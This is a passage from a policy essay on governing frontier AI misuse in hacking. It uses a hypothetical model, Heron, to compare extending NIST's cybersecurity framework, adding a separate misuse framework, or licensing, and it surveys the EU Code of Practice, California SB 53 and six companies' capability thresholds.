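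A shutdown would also harm legitimate users. The hospital's own security team might be using Heron to fight off an intruder that night. A better first step would be a rehearsed downgrade. Within an hour, the company would send cybersecurity requests from everyone except vetted defenders to an older model and handle other requests as usual. It would also name in advance the person who can order the downgrade. OpenAI's experience in June shows why, since its on-call staff advised that a test could continue after an alert.

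Ortega would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Coordination would be particularly useful if intruders were using several companies' models, because each company can close only its own accounts.

### Recover

Recover ordinarily means restoring systems, checking that they work and returning to normal operations. But if Heron was operating normally when it helped the intruders, restoring it would bring back the same danger. Before putting Heron back online, the company has to change something, such as a classifier or the rules on who gets access, and test the result.

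The company can't take back what Heron has already given out. The intruders still have the attack code and whatever they learned. Recovery therefore has to include helping people outside the company. As a control, staff could search the logs for every software flaw that Heron helped the intruders exploit, report each one to the software's maker with a suggested fix, and warn the organizations the intruders had targeted. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, staff can do this only for the past month.

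The incident would also end at a different point. It ends for the company's own systems when the service is working again, but for everyone else it lasts until users have installed the fixes. Maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them by November.

### How existing documents join security to limits on use

In 2023, Ee and colleagues proposed borrowing from cybersecurity, but they advised developers to start from the AI RMF instead of the CSF because NIST had already written the AI RMF for AI. They also recommended cataloging attackers' methods in two groups. "Effect on model" covers attacks on an AI system, where the system is the threatened asset, and "effect on world" covers attacks that use one, where the system is the hazard. They found that MITRE ATLAS, a standard catalog of attacks on AI, concentrated on the first group and had only one broad entry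 that came close to the second.

Ee and colleagues' approach helps to find missing work. When they compared it with the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023, they found that the commitments could add risk governance, pre-release reviews that depend on test results, and monitoring and incident response after release. But the approach offers few detailed controls. NIST has a catalog of more than 1,000 cybersecurity controls, and Ee and colleagues knew of nothing comparable for frontier AI.

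RAND's 262 controls have since supplied much of the detail for protecting weights. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a list of safeguards against misuse in hacking. The list describes the weaknesses of each safeguard but does not prescribe a combination, and it leaves out measures that protect the models themselves from compromise. Heron's developer would have to use both documents and work out for itself how they fit together.

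The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers both kinds of protection. It applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A provider that finds the risk unacceptable must reduce it to an acceptable level before going further, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Safety measures can include filtering training data and releasing the model in stages. Security measures, which depend on a stated "Security Goal", include keeping intruders and disloyal insiders away from unreleased weights.

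CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Providers don't have to sign the code, but they must comply with the law behind it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that they may show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls were to take effect on August 2, 2026. A recall would work for Heron because it runs on the company's servers.

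California relies more on public disclosure. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk, responds to critical safety incidents, and protects unreleased weights from tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers must update it at least once a year. The law also provides for reporting serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

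Publishing a framework lets outsiders criticize it, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft of one hospital's database would fall well below that. The California Legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need further legislation.

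The code and the law have the same gap, because both create a duty to guard weights before release, and that duty loses its purpose if the company publishes them. There should therefore be a test of whether Heron is safe enough to publish, separate from the decision to offer it by hosted access.

### One model under six companies' thresholds

Developers' frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. Ee and colleagues describe an early version of Anthropic's policy, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Under this policy, a more dangerous model required both stronger security and stronger limits on use. Linking security and limits on use this way is sensible because a single finding about the model triggers both.

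The result depends on how the company words the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum compiled the hacking thresholds that six companies had in place in January 2026. Read literally, the following ones would classify Heron differently:

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Does Heron cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Letting a moderately skilled person find new, valuable flaws and automate attacks on them | Probably not |
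| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Debatable |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Depends on the estimate of harm |
| Meta | Taking over a corporate network that follows best security practice, without human help | No |
| Microsoft ("High") | Meaningfully helping a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | Probably |
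| OpenAI ("High") | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Probably not |

Meta's test depends on how well the target is defended, while Microsoft's depends on how much an unskilled attacker gains. Heron does badly on Meta's test and well on Microsoft's, and a hospital with unpatched servers has more reason to care about Microsoft's. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that terms such as "significant" leave room for developers' judgment. It adds that the frameworks generally don't address how highly skilled groups might use the models, though such groups may be able to do the greatest harm. GTG-1002 was one such group.

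### Extend the CSF, add a framework or require a license

**Extending the CSF** would build on what companies already do. The staff who look for stolen API keys already keep the logs that would reveal a malicious customer, and the rewritten functions for Heron show that the framework can cover both jobs. Ee and colleagues also mention a precedent for including harm to people, since NIST's CSF profile for manufacturing treats maintaining human safety as a goal. A profile for frontier developers could do the same for people outside the company, without burdening the restaurants and insurers that also use the CSF.

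Using a profile would cause confusion. Whoever writes the profile would have to fit misuse under outcomes written for intrusions. Staff would have to remember that "authorized" doesn't mean harmless and that making a model unavailable is sometimes the goal. A company could report good results for access control after checking only its passwords. Changing the CSF would avoid some of this confusion, but NIST revises it only every several years.

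A separate misuse framework could use its own terms, as NIST's privacy framework does. Misuse also calls for different experts, including toxicologists, fraud investigators and people who test models. NIST AI 800-1 already contains much of what such a framework would need, though it is still a draft.

A second framework divides responsibility between two teams, and some cases will involve both. When an activist uses stolen API keys to attack a political party, the security team may see a stolen password and the misuse team a suspicious customer, and each may expect the other to act. The two frameworks would need a shared definition of an incident, and Ortega's definition could serve for the most serious cases. With a shared definition, a separate framework seems better than an extended CSF because it could state outcomes about users and outputs directly. Neither framework would be binding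 unless a government made it so.

**Licensing the most capable models** is the only one of the three that directly changes who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the other two, the chatbot company can still release Heron after reading all the guidance. A licensing agency could make permission to offer Heron depend on all three boundaries together and require the company to show that it can withdraw the model quickly.

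Ortega proposes an agency that would have extensive access to the model when investigating incidents, and could then require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures. The proposal draws on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The agency's main powers would apply after an incident, whereas a licensing requirement would let it refuse permission before a model's first release.

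Licensing has the greatest drawbacks, because it needs scarce experts, burdens small developers most and may keep useful tools from defenders. It would also do little about an equally capable open model from a country without such a rule. In the United States, it would reverse the policy of the June 2026 executive order, which ruled out mandatory licensing.

Delay matters particularly for hacking capabilities because defenders' head start lasts only until open models catch up. If a review of Heron took three months and open models reached the same level in six, defenders would lose half their head start. The agency could avoid most of that loss by letting vetted defenders use Heron during the review and reserving its full scrutiny for the decision to open it to the public.
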